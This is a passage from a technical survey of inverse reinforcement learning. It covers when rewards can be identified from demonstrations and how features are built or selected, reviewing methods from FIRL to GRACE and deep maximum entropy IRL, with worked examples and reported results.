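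Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the blocks I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, and stack the results for all k actions into one matrix M with nk rows and 2n columns. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

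rank M = 2n − 1

The rank cannot reach 2n, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. If only the discount factors differ, it is enough to check that the stacked differences T_a₁ − T_a, between the first action and each of the others, have rank n − 1. In the two rooms, the matrix for going to room 1 minus the matrix for going to room 2 has (1, −1) in both rows, so its rank is 1, as required. Behaviour under two discount factors therefore determines any reward on the four transitions, up to a constant.

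A second environment also shows when a learner has only copied the policy, because the myopic reward log π produces the same behaviour under any dynamics and any discount factor. The demonstrator with reward 3E − C moves from room 1 to room 2 about 92% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 95% at γ = 0.9, but the log π reward learned at γ = 0.5 predicts 92% for both.

The main assumption is that the reward is the same in both environments, and the data can partly test it. The log-odds of choosing room 2 differ between the two rooms by an amount that does not depend on γ. If that difference changes between the two data sets, no shared reward can explain both. Two demonstrators with different rewards could still pass this test. The learner must also know the dynamics, the noise level and both discount factors, and nobody can directly observe a person's discount factor. Changing the dynamics is often more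 practical than changing the discount factor. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single demonstrator adapt while the environment changes.

If the environments are nearly alike, a small error in the learner's estimate of the expert's choices can cause a large error in its estimate of w_S, even when the rank condition holds. Suppose the learner estimates the probability of a choice as 74% when it is really 73%, an error of about 0.05 in the log-odds. If the two environments have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, this shifts the estimate of w_S by about 0.13. If the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.51, it shifts the estimate by about 5. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well conditioned the equations are. Rolland and colleagues consider a learner that has only estimated the transition matrices, with an error of at most ε in each. They show that the true matrices satisfy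 the rank condition if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated M exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

In experiments, all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions had the required rank of 35. A 10-by-10 grid also met the rank condition when the demonstrators' moves were random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Two variants therefore seem to be enough for environments without special structure.

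### Rewards that no environment reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators identifies the reward if the state contains an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state that evolves the same way whatever the demonstrator does. Such variables, like the weather, are common. They prevent identification because someone who enjoys sunshine but cannot influence it will act exactly like someone who does not care about it.

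This ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable stays out of reach. More generally, a learner can sometimes plan correctly in a third environment without having identified the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. This means that adding the third environment to the matrix raises its rank by n, which is just enough to determine the n new soft values.

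One test used a grid where wind pushes the demonstrator around. The wind direction is exogenous, and the reward remained ambiguous however many demonstrators were added. But after four demonstrators with different wind distributions, further ones contributed nothing, and the learned reward gave the right policy for new wind distributions. Similarly, ambiguity about the reward for sunshine would become a problem only in an environment where the robot could control how much sunlight gets in, for example by opening the blinds.

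Known features can remove even this ambiguity. For d linearly independent features, Rolland and colleagues extend the matrix with a block containing the feature values. The learner recovers the weights exactly if the extended matrix has rank 2n + d. If the features can add up to a constant reward, the required rank is 2n + d − 1, and the constant stays undetermined. The condition rules out any combination of features that is a shaping term in both environments. For example, "entering room 2" minus twice "starting in room 2" is a shaping term at γ = 0.5, but no multiple of it is a shaping term at γ = 0.9, so the learner recovers both weights.

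Restricting the reward to a few features can greatly reduce the ambiguity. In a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, the state combines the firm's capital with an exogenous productivity shock. With 400 states and two environments, the matrix had rank 552, far below the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then restricted the reward to three features: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The extended matrix had rank 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

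But somebody had to supply the three features. If the learner builds its own features, one of them can be an arbitrary function of the productivity shock, and the ambiguity returns. A second environment does improve coverage if it reaches new states. For example, moving the laptop to the right end of the table lets the learner distinguish "distance to the laptop" from "distance to the left end". The rank condition does not measure this benefit because it assumes that the learner already knows the policy in every state.

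### Fixing the reward by convention

With one demonstrator and one environment, a learner can still obtain a single answer by imposing a normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats a broad family of these. For each state, the user chooses weights μ(a|s) over the actions, which sum to 1, and a target value g(s), and requires that

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

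Equal weights and a target of zero make the rewards in each state average to zero. Putting all the weight on one action, the anchor, fixes that action's reward. Economists often choose "do nothing" as the anchor and set its reward to zero.

The method has two steps. In the first, the learner estimates the policy by training a classifier to predict the action from the state. The logarithm of the estimated policy is already a reward that fits. The second step finds the shaping term that makes this reward obey the convention, by solving

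Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')]

where a' is drawn from μ in the next state. This equation is linear in Q, and standard regression methods can solve it. The normalised reward is then

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s)

The paper proves that exactly one reward fits the behaviour and satisfies the normalisation. It also reports more accurate rewards than DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a fixed anchor action. DeepPQR did worse when demonstrators rarely chose the anchor or had many actions to choose from.

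The convention makes the reward unique here, and the two-room example shows how much the choice of convention matters. All the rewards below produce the same behaviour at γ = 0.5. The last column gives the probability of moving from room 1 to room 2 if γ rises to 0.9.

| Convention | Reward on 1→1, 1→2, 2→1, 2→2 | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true reward) | 0, 2, −1, 3 | 92% | 95% |
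| Rewards average zero in each room | −1, 1, −2, 2 | 92% | 95% |
| Going to room 1 earns zero | 0, 1.5, 0, 3.5 | 92% | 96% |
| Staying put earns zero | 0, 5, −7, 0 | 92% | 50% |

Requiring rewards to average to zero in each room happens to work here, because the true reward averages 1 in both rooms and the convention only shifts it by a constant. Requiring that staying put earn zero fails badly, though it seems equally harmless. Under that reward, the demonstrator earns 5 for moving to room 2 and nothing for staying there. At γ = 0.9 it loses little by delaying the move, so it delays half the time.

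Behaviour in one environment cannot be used to test a normalisation, because every normalisation has a reward that fits that behaviour perfectly. The paper also proves that comparing policies in that environment requires no normalisation, since every reward that fits the behaviour ranks the policies correctly.

Sometimes a normalisation adds real knowledge, as when a firm knows that an unused option pays nothing. The paper also suggests using recorded outcomes. For example, if a hospital has data on how patients in each state fared under the demonstrator's own policy, the average outcome can serve as g(s), with μ set to that policy. This works only if the recorded outcome is what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

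Normalising the reward is also risky when the features are unknown. The rewards in the last two rows are not weighted sums of "entering room 2" and "changing rooms", even with a constant added. So a learner that normalised the reward first and then searched for features to explain it would reject these two features, even though they are correct.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Another approach is to assume that the true reward is simple in some way, often that it depends only on the state. Adversarial IRL, a neural-network method, relies on this assumption for its guarantee of recovering the reward. Rolland and colleagues point out that one demonstrator is enough to identify a state-only reward, up to a constant, under the same rank condition that makes two discount factors sufficient for a general reward. The two rooms satisfy this condition.

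The data can sometimes refute this assumption. A state-only reward in the two rooms always gives the same odds of choosing room 2 from either room. The demonstrator with reward 3E − C has higher odds from room 2 than from room 1, so no state-only reward fits. But if the true reward is 1 for entering room 2, the odds are the same from both rooms, so the data don't refute the assumption even though it is false. The learner then concludes that being in room 2 is worth 2, and at γ = 0.9 it predicts an 86% chance of choosing room 2 when the true chance is 73%.

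Rewards that change over time allow different assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers tasks with a fixed number of steps. The shaping ambiguity is worse in these tasks because the demonstrator may want different things at different times.

Shehab and colleagues first assume that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the longest stretch of time that one constant reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and repeats this until it reaches the first step. Testing a stretch only requires checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. They prove that this greedy procedure runs in polynomial time and finds the smallest possible number of changes. Within a stretch, however, several rewards may still fit, and the algorithm picks any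 of them.

Their other assumption is that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of the same few features, with weights that change over time. The learner knows neither the features nor the weights. If the rewards form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each time step, the rank of that matrix is the smallest number of features that can produce all the rewards. Shehab and colleagues therefore search for the lowest-rank matrix that explains the behaviour. Minimising rank is hard in general, so they propose minimising a convex substitute.

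Weights that change over time can avoid collapse, because they expose the learner to several combinations of the features. If the weights never change, the matrix has rank 1 and the learner is left with a single feature. Several demonstrators with different goals can substitute for several time steps. The mixing ambiguity remains, since any invertible mixture of the features produces the same matrix.

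The simplest explanation can also be false. For example, a demonstrator in the two rooms could make three choices, with γ = 0.5. It earns 1 for entering room 2 at the first choice, nothing for entering it at the second, and 2 if it starts the third in room 2. These rewards involve two features, but a reward of 2 for starting the third choice in room 2 has the same effect as a reward of 1 for entering it at the second. One feature, "entering room 2", therefore explains all of the demonstrator's behavior. A search for the lowest rank will select that explanation, and no amount of data from this task would correct the mistake.

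### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A learner with no further data and no credible assumptions can choose a sensible representative of the many rewards that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this choice for a robot that must act in a new environment.

Most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations. Worst-case methods consider all the rewards that fit and choose the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. These policies can be very cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the policy with the smallest average shortfall. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average. The robot can therefore find this policy by planning with only the average reward, called the centroid.

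Suppose the only candidates in the two rooms were a reward of 1 for entering room 2 and a reward of 2 for starting there. Averaging them gives a reward of 0.5 for entering and 1 for starting. At γ = 0.9, the average reward predicts that the demonstrator will choose room 2 about 80% of the time, between the 73% and 86% that the candidates predict. Whichever candidate is correct, the average's prediction has a smaller error than the other candidate's, though it is still wrong.

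The set of fitting rewards is infinite and unbounded, so it has no average until someone chooses bounds. Lazzati and Metelli show that one natural choice, weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, is biased because some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others. The learner therefore expects some behaviours more than others before it sees any demonstrations. To avoid this, they construct bounded sets that give each policy an equal share and derive formulas for the centroids of these sets.

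The centroid removes none of the ambiguity, and its position depends on how one defines neutrality. Neutrality between policies is a reasonable principle, but demonstrations cannot confirm it. Averaging may even be counterproductive for learning features, because the average of the two candidates above uses both features, while each candidate uses only one.

### What would make the features unique?

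Even if all this worked and the learner knew the true reward in every state, it could still mix the features or replace them with a single feature without changing those rewards. To narrow down the features, it needs some information about them beyond the reward values.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind in a different setting, where the data record which of two responses to a prompt people prefer. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. The reward model may learn to reward irrelevant features, such as length, and the language model may then exploit them.

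The theorem divides what there is to know about a text into relevant factors z_c, such as correctness, and spurious factors z_n, such as length. It assumes that the text's representation is an invertible function of the two together, and that the reward depends only on z_c and noise. There are several environments, which may differ in how the spurious factors behave but share the same relationship between z_c and the reward. A learned representation must then meet three conditions:

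1. The environments vary enough. Any set of factor values whose definition involves z_n has a different probability in at least two of them.
2. The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
3. The learned representation is sufficient for predicting the reward, and z_c is minimal, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous for this purpose.

Under these conditions, the learned representation equals z_c up to an invertible transformation. To prove this, suppose the representation depended on length. Then some range of its values would correspond to a set that involves length. By the first condition, this set would be more probable in one environment than in another, which contradicts the second condition. So the representation depends only on z_c. If it merged two different values of z_c, it would be a more compressed summary that still predicted the reward, and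 z_c would not have been minimal.

For a robot, this would mean separating the laptop's position from whatever happened to accompany it in the demonstrations. It would not identify "distance to the laptop" as a feature, because the theorem recovers the relevant factors only as a block, up to a transformation that need not be linear. This leaves more ambiguity than mixing does, since a nonlinear transformation can change which rewards the learner can write as weighted sums.

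The theorem does not prevent collapse either. If the reward depends on correctness and clarity only through one weighted sum, plus noise, then that sum is enough to predict the reward. A minimal z_c is therefore the sum, and the theorem applies to it rather than to correctness and clarity separately.

The conditions are also demanding. The first cannot hold exactly when there are finitely many environments and the factors vary continuously, because Lyapunov's theorem on the range of vector measures implies that some set involving the spurious factors has the same probability in every environment. The proof needs the condition only for sets that the learned representation can pick out, so a weaker version might be enough for simpler representations. The second condition can be tested with labelled environments, but Yang and colleagues do not use any in training. Their method limits how much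 information the relevant part can carry and penalises the other part for predicting preferences. Neither step directly enforces the invariance that the theorem requires.

Their experiments suggest that the separation is useful. When they replaced the correct final answer of a mathematical solution with a wrong one, their model lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. In another test, they added a stock opening phrase mostly to the preferred responses in the training data. This lowered their model's accuracy on the main test sets by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. These tests show that their model relies more on the right information, but not that it has recovered the true factors.

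To apply the theorem to demonstrations, the learner would first have to remove the shaping ambiguity. People in these comparisons judge complete responses, whereas a demonstrator's choices also reflect planning. If the ambiguity remains, the factors the learner identifies as "relevant" may include anything that helps predict the demonstrator's future, such as how slippery the table is.

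## Can the features be built or selected from a list of candidates?

The theorems so far do not cover how a learner gets its features. One practical approach is to ask a person for a long list of crude components, most of them irrelevant, and have an algorithm find the few combinations that matter. Such a list is much easier to write than the features themselves. For the coffee robot, it might include "hand within 20 cm of the laptop", "hand over the left half of the table" and "cup full". The person does not have to say which of these affect the reward.

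The algorithm has to look for combinations because a weighted sum of components is often not enough. Suppose the demonstrator avoids the laptop only when the cup is full. A linear reward has a single weight for being near the laptop, which applies whether the cup is full or empty. The logical conjunction "near the laptop and cup full" expresses the preference in one feature.

### Growing features on a tree

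*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that searches for such conjunctions. It starts with no features and alternates between two steps.

The optimisation step assigns a reward to every state, and these rewards may lie outside the span of the current features. They must make every demonstrated action optimal. Among the rewards that do so, FIRL picks the one closest to the span:

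minimise ‖R − Proj_Φ(R)‖², subject to every demonstrated action being optimal under R

Here Proj_Φ(R) is the reward in the span closest to R. Where the two differ, the current features are too coarse to explain the demonstrations. Ordinary IRL instead keeps the reward inside the span and accepts some misfit to the behaviour.

The fitting step turns R into new features by growing a regression tree. The tree splits the states with yes-or-no questions, each about one component, until the states at each leaf have similar rewards. Each leaf becomes a feature, equal to 1 for the states that reach it and 0 for all others. The answers along the path to a leaf form a conjunction, such as "near the laptop and cup full". To keep the tree small, Levine and colleagues stop splitting a leaf once its average reward is good enough to keep the demonstrated actions optimal. The new features replace the old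 ones, and the optimisation step runs again.

This also avoids the difficulty of judging a new feature whose weight starts at zero. FIRL fits its features to a reward that is already outside the span of the previous features, so the reward determines what the new ones need to explain.

One test used a simulated three-lane highway with two driving styles. The "lawful" demonstrator drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drove fast except near police cars. The baselines included Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for weights that make the demonstrated path beat all others by a margin. MMPBoost extends MMP with new features, which it gets by training classifiers to distinguish the demonstrator's path from the best path under the current reward. These are the results for the lawful style:

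| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance in feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The closest baseline, MMPBoost, had the advantage of starting from one speed feature that the researchers knew was relevant. It matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly and mispredicted only slightly more actions than FIRL. But on a new stretch of highway it sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful demonstrator avoided. Levine and colleagues suggest this is because MMPBoost's classifiers compare only two paths, while FIRL's optimisation step covers the whole state space.

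### Demonstrators who make mistakes

FIRL requires every demonstrated action to be optimal. If the demonstrator makes one mistake, FIRL must find a reward that makes the mistake optimal, and it may add branches to the tree to do so.

A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assumed a soft-optimal demonstrator instead. They also replaced the tree with a Gaussian process, a flexible model in which similar states have similar rewards. The covariance between the rewards of states x and y is

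k(x,y) = β exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (x_k − y_k)²)

where x_k is the value of component k, β sets the overall variance of the reward, and λ_k measures how relevant the component is. (A small correction for numerical stability is left out.) If λ_k is close to zero, two states can differ in component k and still have the same reward. The method learns the relevance weights together with the reward, and a penalty favours weights near zero. It therefore reports which components matter, but not how they combine.

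Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, including on new grids with the objects rearranged. FIRL did consistently worse, and one of its rewards was so complicated that the demonstrator's mistakes were optimal under it.

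The highway results show why it is better to test a learned reward in new environments. With yes-or-no components, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the highway where it learned, but much better on new highways. The earlier methods found a reasonable reward for the first highway but expressed it in the wrong features.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) combines readable conjunctions with tolerance for mistakes. Each component can appear in a conjunction, appear negated, or be absent, so M components allow up to 3^M conjunctions, or about 600 trillion for the 31 components in their highway test. Their prior favours a small number of conjunctions built from few components, without fixing that number in advance. They use random sampling to find sets of features and weights that explain the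 demonstrations well.

On a version of the coloured grid, Choi and Kim's method used 4 features, while FIRL produced 21. One reason is that FIRL's features are the leaves of a tree, which never overlap, so every state has exactly one active feature, whereas Choi and Kim's conjunctions can overlap and add up. Two of their four features were exactly the regions that defined the true reward. The other two involved a third colour that had no effect on it. In the true reward, the penalty was twice the bonus everywhere. In the learned reward, it was about 2.2 times the bonus near objects of the third colour and about 1.3 times further away. The learned reward therefore still depended on an irrelevant colour, though the features are readable enough for a person to notice this.

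### Generating the candidates by formula

A robot's state is usually a list of continuous numbers rather than yes-or-no components. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) builds its candidates from every state variable, its square, and the product of every pair of variables. For a pole balanced on a cart, whose state has four numbers, this gives 14 candidates.

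These candidates have a statistical justification. A policy that matches the demonstrator's expected value for all of them also matches the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states, because the covariance is E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ. But using all of them can let chance correlations into the reward, so the method selects a few. It relies on the maximum entropy model, in which

log p(τ|w) = w·f(τ) − log Z(w)

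Since Z is the same for every trajectory, a feature that matters for the reward should tend to vary with the log-probability of the trajectory. The selection works as follows:

1. Estimate how densely the demonstrator's states cluster around each point of the state space.
2. Score each trajectory by adding up the log-densities of its states.
3. For each candidate, compute its total along each trajectory and test how strongly these totals correlate with the scores.
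4. Keep the candidates with the strongest correlations and fit their weights with maximum entropy IRL.

The selection takes little computation because it requires no planning. However, the score measures how typical a trajectory is, which is not quite how rewarding it is, so a trajectory that starts in an unusual position gets a low score even if the demonstrator then does everything right. Testing candidates one at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination.

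Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with 100 or 200 demonstrations from a trained agent. On the cart-and-pole task, the selected features scored 455 out of a possible 500, compared with 115 for the full set of candidates, 93 for hand-picked features and 8 for the raw state. The other two tasks were swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a two-link arm. On these, the full set scored about as well as the selected features, but the selected features brought the distribution of states closer to the demonstrator's.

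The features selected for the cart and pole cannot be those of the true reward, which is 1 for every step that the pole stays up and so does not vary with the state until the pole falls. The polynomial describes where a good controller keeps the cart and pole. This is enough to imitate the controller, but if the cart had to work from one end of the track, a reward for staying near the demonstrator's usual position could hinder it.

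### A reward short enough to read

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It adds products of three variables to the candidates and scores each trajectory by how probable each state is given the one before. A state with 17 numbers then has 1,139 candidates, far more than the 100 to 150 demonstrations used per task. The new score takes the order of the states into account, but it also depends on how predictable the robot's motion is. A feature could therefore rank highly because it matters for the dynamics, even if the demonstrator does not care about it.

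The next table gives average scores under the true reward. AIRL is adversarial IRL, which here used a neural network with 609 parameters as its reward.

| Robot | Features selected | Raw state as features | Selected features | AIRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 4,923 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 1,157 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 1,222 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
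| Ant | 20 | 1,681 | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

Feature selection helped most on Walker2d and Hopper. On HalfCheetah it scored only 12% higher than the raw state, and on Ant the scores varied so much between runs that its apparent win over the demonstrator may be due to chance.

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot whose true reward is the distance it covers minus a penalty for using its motors. Neither quantity is part of the state. The learned reward correlates at 0.78 with the true one across the demonstrations, and half of its twelve terms involve the forward velocity s₈:

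(1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁) s₈

The method succeeded in finding forward velocity without anyone pointing it out. Doubling the coefficient of s₈ made the robot faster on average and halving the coefficient made it slower, but the speeds varied too widely for this small test to provide strong evidence.

The other terms are harder to defend. The variables are normalised, so a value of −3 means three standard deviations below average. If s₁₁ is −3 while s₀ and s₁₆ are average, the bracket equals 1.59 − 1.71 = −0.12, and the reward penalises running forward, which nothing in the task calls for. The terms that cause this penalty probably describe how this demonstrator's joints moved as it ran. A reader can find the problem with a line of arithmetic, but finding it in a network with 609 parameters would be much harder.

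### Letting a language model write the reward

Polynomials are poorly suited to many tasks. For example, no short polynomial expresses "the timer shows six hours". *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program, so the candidate features are whatever the model can express in code.

The language model first reads demonstrations and writes an initial set of programs. An evolutionary search then improves them over up to 100 generations. In each generation, the search picks promising programs and gives the language model their code, along with states they scored incorrectly. The language model writes revised versions, and the search keeps the best. A program does well if it gives high rewards to the demonstrator's states and low rewards to negative examples, which are states from other behaviour, initially that of a random policy.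 If needed, the method trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's states to the negative examples.

Most of the tests used BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as "go to the red ball". With eight demonstrations per task, agents trained on the generated rewards succeeded 92% of the time in a multi-task test, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the learner's, succeeded 31% of the time with 2,000 demonstrations per task. On some tasks, agents did better with GRACE's rewards than with the true reward. Agents receive the true reward only when they succeed, while the generated programs also reward partial progress, so agents can learn from them faster.

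The comparison slightly overstates what GRACE shows about IRL. BabyAI episodes end on success, so Sapora and colleagues label only the last state of each demonstration as positive. The learner therefore sees examples of the goal and does not have to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. GAIL had the same labels. In the multi-task test, the program also receives the instruction in words.

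The language model may also have seen BabyAI's public code in training, so Sapora and colleagues designed three new tasks. Agents trained on the true reward rarely or never solved two of them, so those two are of little use for judging the generated rewards. On the third, opening the door that matches the colour of a key, GRACE reached 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward. This is a weak result, though one task is not much evidence.

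GRACE also worked on MuJoCo's walking robots. Agents trained with its rewards achieved 77% to 98% of the score they achieved with the true reward, depending on the robot and the language model. In the same tests, AIRL with 200 demonstrations scored 4,308 on Ant, against 6,239 for the true reward. The tests in the previous table used a different simulator, but this result makes it likely that AIRL's negative score on Ant there reflects limited data or tuning more than a limit of the method.

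In one of the generated rewards, for the one-legged Hopper, the language model worked from a list of unnamed state variables. The largest weight is a bonus of 3 per unit for positive values of variable 5, which is the forward velocity in the standard Hopper task, so this term is close to the true reward. Most of the other terms are penalties. The program subtracts any positive value of variables 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, with the comment "learner indicator", meaning that positive values were common in the learner's states. Such a term can help to separate the learner's states from the demonstrator's without having anything to do with what the demonstrator wanted, and it may stop working when the learner changes.

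The comments aren't reliable either. One describes a "strong bonus" when variables 0 and 1 are negative, because the demonstrator's usually are. But the code adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty, and a later line subtracts a further half, so the reward is highest when both variables are zero. The search scores programs by the numbers they return, so a misleading comment doesn't affect a program's score.

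A program for BabyAI is easier to understand. It returns 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent and 1/(1+d) otherwise, where d is the distance to the target. These features are sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to put off facing the target. An agent standing next to the target and facing away earns 0.5 per step. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, waiting one step before turning to face the target is worth 0.5 + 99.9 = 100.4, which is more than the 100 for turning at once. A success rate would not reveal this delay if the agent turned round before time ran out.

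### What a longer list can and cannot fix

Restricting the features to a fixed vocabulary removes most of the mixing ambiguity. In the two-room example, "entering room 2" minus "changing rooms" is −1 on one transition, so it cannot be a conjunction, which is always 0 or 1. But the choice between the two versions still comes from the vocabulary, not the demonstrations.

FIRL only partly solves collapse. The leaves of its tree divide up a single demonstrator's reward, so if that demonstrator treats laptops and phones alike, nothing in the demonstrations leads FIRL to separate them. Modeling someone who cares only about laptops then requires a new tree. But the components remain available to build it, which is an advantage over a method that keeps only the learned reward.

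The vocabulary does not fix gaps in what the demonstrations cover. If the laptop never moves from the left end of the table, a preference for small trees cannot distinguish "near the laptop" from "over the left half of the table". GRACE made this kind of mistake on a task that required opening two doors in a set order, often proposing rewards that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues note that an example of the wrong behaviour easily fixes such errors, but somebody has to know that the example is needed. Readable features help because a person who sees "left half of the table" in a reward for protecting laptops can remove it. Other methods build on this by having a language model edit the features after a person corrects the robot.

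The main condition, which Choi and Kim state openly, is that the person must supply every component that might influence the reward. A longer list is less likely to omit one, but it can also hide an omission. Suppose the list omits "cup full". If the list is short, no tree can separate the trips on which the demonstrator avoids the laptop from the others, and the person can see from the poor fit that something may be missing. If the list also contains hundreds of thresholds on the arm's position, some conjunction of them may happen to pick out the trips with a full cup. The learned reward then fits the demonstrations well, so the person has no sign of the omission until the reward fails on the next trip.

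## How does a neural network learn features and reward in one optimisation?

A neural network does not need a list of candidates. Each of its layers computes new quantities from the layer before, and training adjusts all the layers together. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner use such a network as the reward function in maximum entropy IRL. If the output layer is linear, the reward is

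r(s) = w·φ(s)

where φ(s) is the last hidden layer and w contains the output weights. This is the classical linear reward again, except that φ now has parameters of its own, θ, which the learner fits along with w.

### Training on visit gaps

The maximum entropy gradient compares the demonstrator's features with the model's. When each state has its own reward, it compares visits instead:

∂L/∂r(s) = n_D(s) − n(s) = Δ(s)

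where n_D(s) is the demonstrator's average number of visits to s, and n(s) is the expected number under the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. The chain rule turns this visit gap Δ(s) into a gradient for the network:

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s Δ(s) ∂r(s)/∂θ

Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the network on every state to get its reward.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for these rewards.
3. Follow the policy forward from the starting state to get the expected visits.
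4. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrated ones.
5. Backpropagate the gaps through the network and update all its weights.

Steps 2 to 4 are the same as in Ziebart and colleagues' method, and a network with a single linear layer reproduces that method exactly. Wulfmeier and colleagues also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts as a prior.

On the coloured grid that Levine and colleagues used, the network eventually matched their Gaussian process, but it needed more demonstrations. It did better on a new benchmark called Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue and the inputs are the colours of the nine cells around the agent. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Choi and Kim's conjunctions suit this badly, because there are 126 patterns with four blue cells and another 126 with five.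 A network can count the blue cells instead. If n is the count, four hidden units are enough:

r = max(0, n−3) − 3 max(0, n−4) + 3 max(0, n−5) − max(0, n−6)

This equals 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 for every other count. With 128 demonstrations, the trained network reconstructed the reward accurately, while the Gaussian process gave wrong rewards for patterns that were not in the demonstrations.

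The inputs in these tests were already well chosen, so Wulfmeier and colleagues reran both benchmarks with inputs that showed only which object occupied each cell. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter everywhere on the grid, had to extract the distances and counts. The network needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached the level reached with the supplied features. That level was the upper limit because the supplied features define the true reward in these benchmarks.

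The method solves the whole MDP at every update, so it needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states. These requirements are reasonable for maps, where the method is still used. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) applies it to docking a boat. One block of convolutional layers computes the features, and another combines them with the boat's motion to produce a map of rewards.

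### What the gradient does to the features

To see what the demonstrations contribute to φ, suppose for a moment that every state has its own free feature vector, with no network to compute it. The gradients are then

∂L/∂φ(s) = Δ(s) w
∂L/∂w = Σ_s Δ(s) φ(s)

At any step, the features of every state move parallel to w. In the coffee example, the visit gap above the laptop is −0.23 at the start of training. If w is (2, 1), the gradient for that state's features is (−0.47, −0.23). A state that the demonstrator visits more than expected moves the opposite way. States differ only in how far and which way they move along w, because the demonstrations provide one number per state, the visit gap. A change in φ(s) at right angles to w would not change the reward, so it would not change the likelihood either.

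The direction can turn during training, since w changes too. But if both updates use the same small step size, the matrix

Σ_s φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ − wwᵀ

stays constant, because the two terms change at the same rate. When training starts from very small values, this matrix starts near zero and remains there. Once the weights have grown, Σ_s φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ is therefore almost equal to wwᵀ, which is only possible if every state's feature vector is nearly a multiple of w. The d features have become d copies of the reward at different scales. This is collapse, and here the training produces it, whereas the likelihood alone merely permits it. Weight decay makes it worse. If it acts equally on φ and w, it shrinks the matrix towards zero and so removes whatever variety the starting values had.

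A real network computes φ(s) from shared weights, and this changes the picture. Take a hidden unit φ_j(s) = max(0, θ_j·x(s)), where x(s) is the input for state s. Its gradient is

∂L/∂θ_j = w_j Σ Δ(s) x(s), summed over the states where the unit is active

Two units that are active in different states receive different sums, so they can develop into different features. The four units in the Binaryworld formula could arise this way.

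The visit gaps are still the only information from the demonstrator. The units differ because of the inputs, the architecture and the random starting weights. Shared weights also determine the reward in states the demonstrator never visited, since an update for one state changes the reward of others with similar inputs.

### Uncertainty over the features

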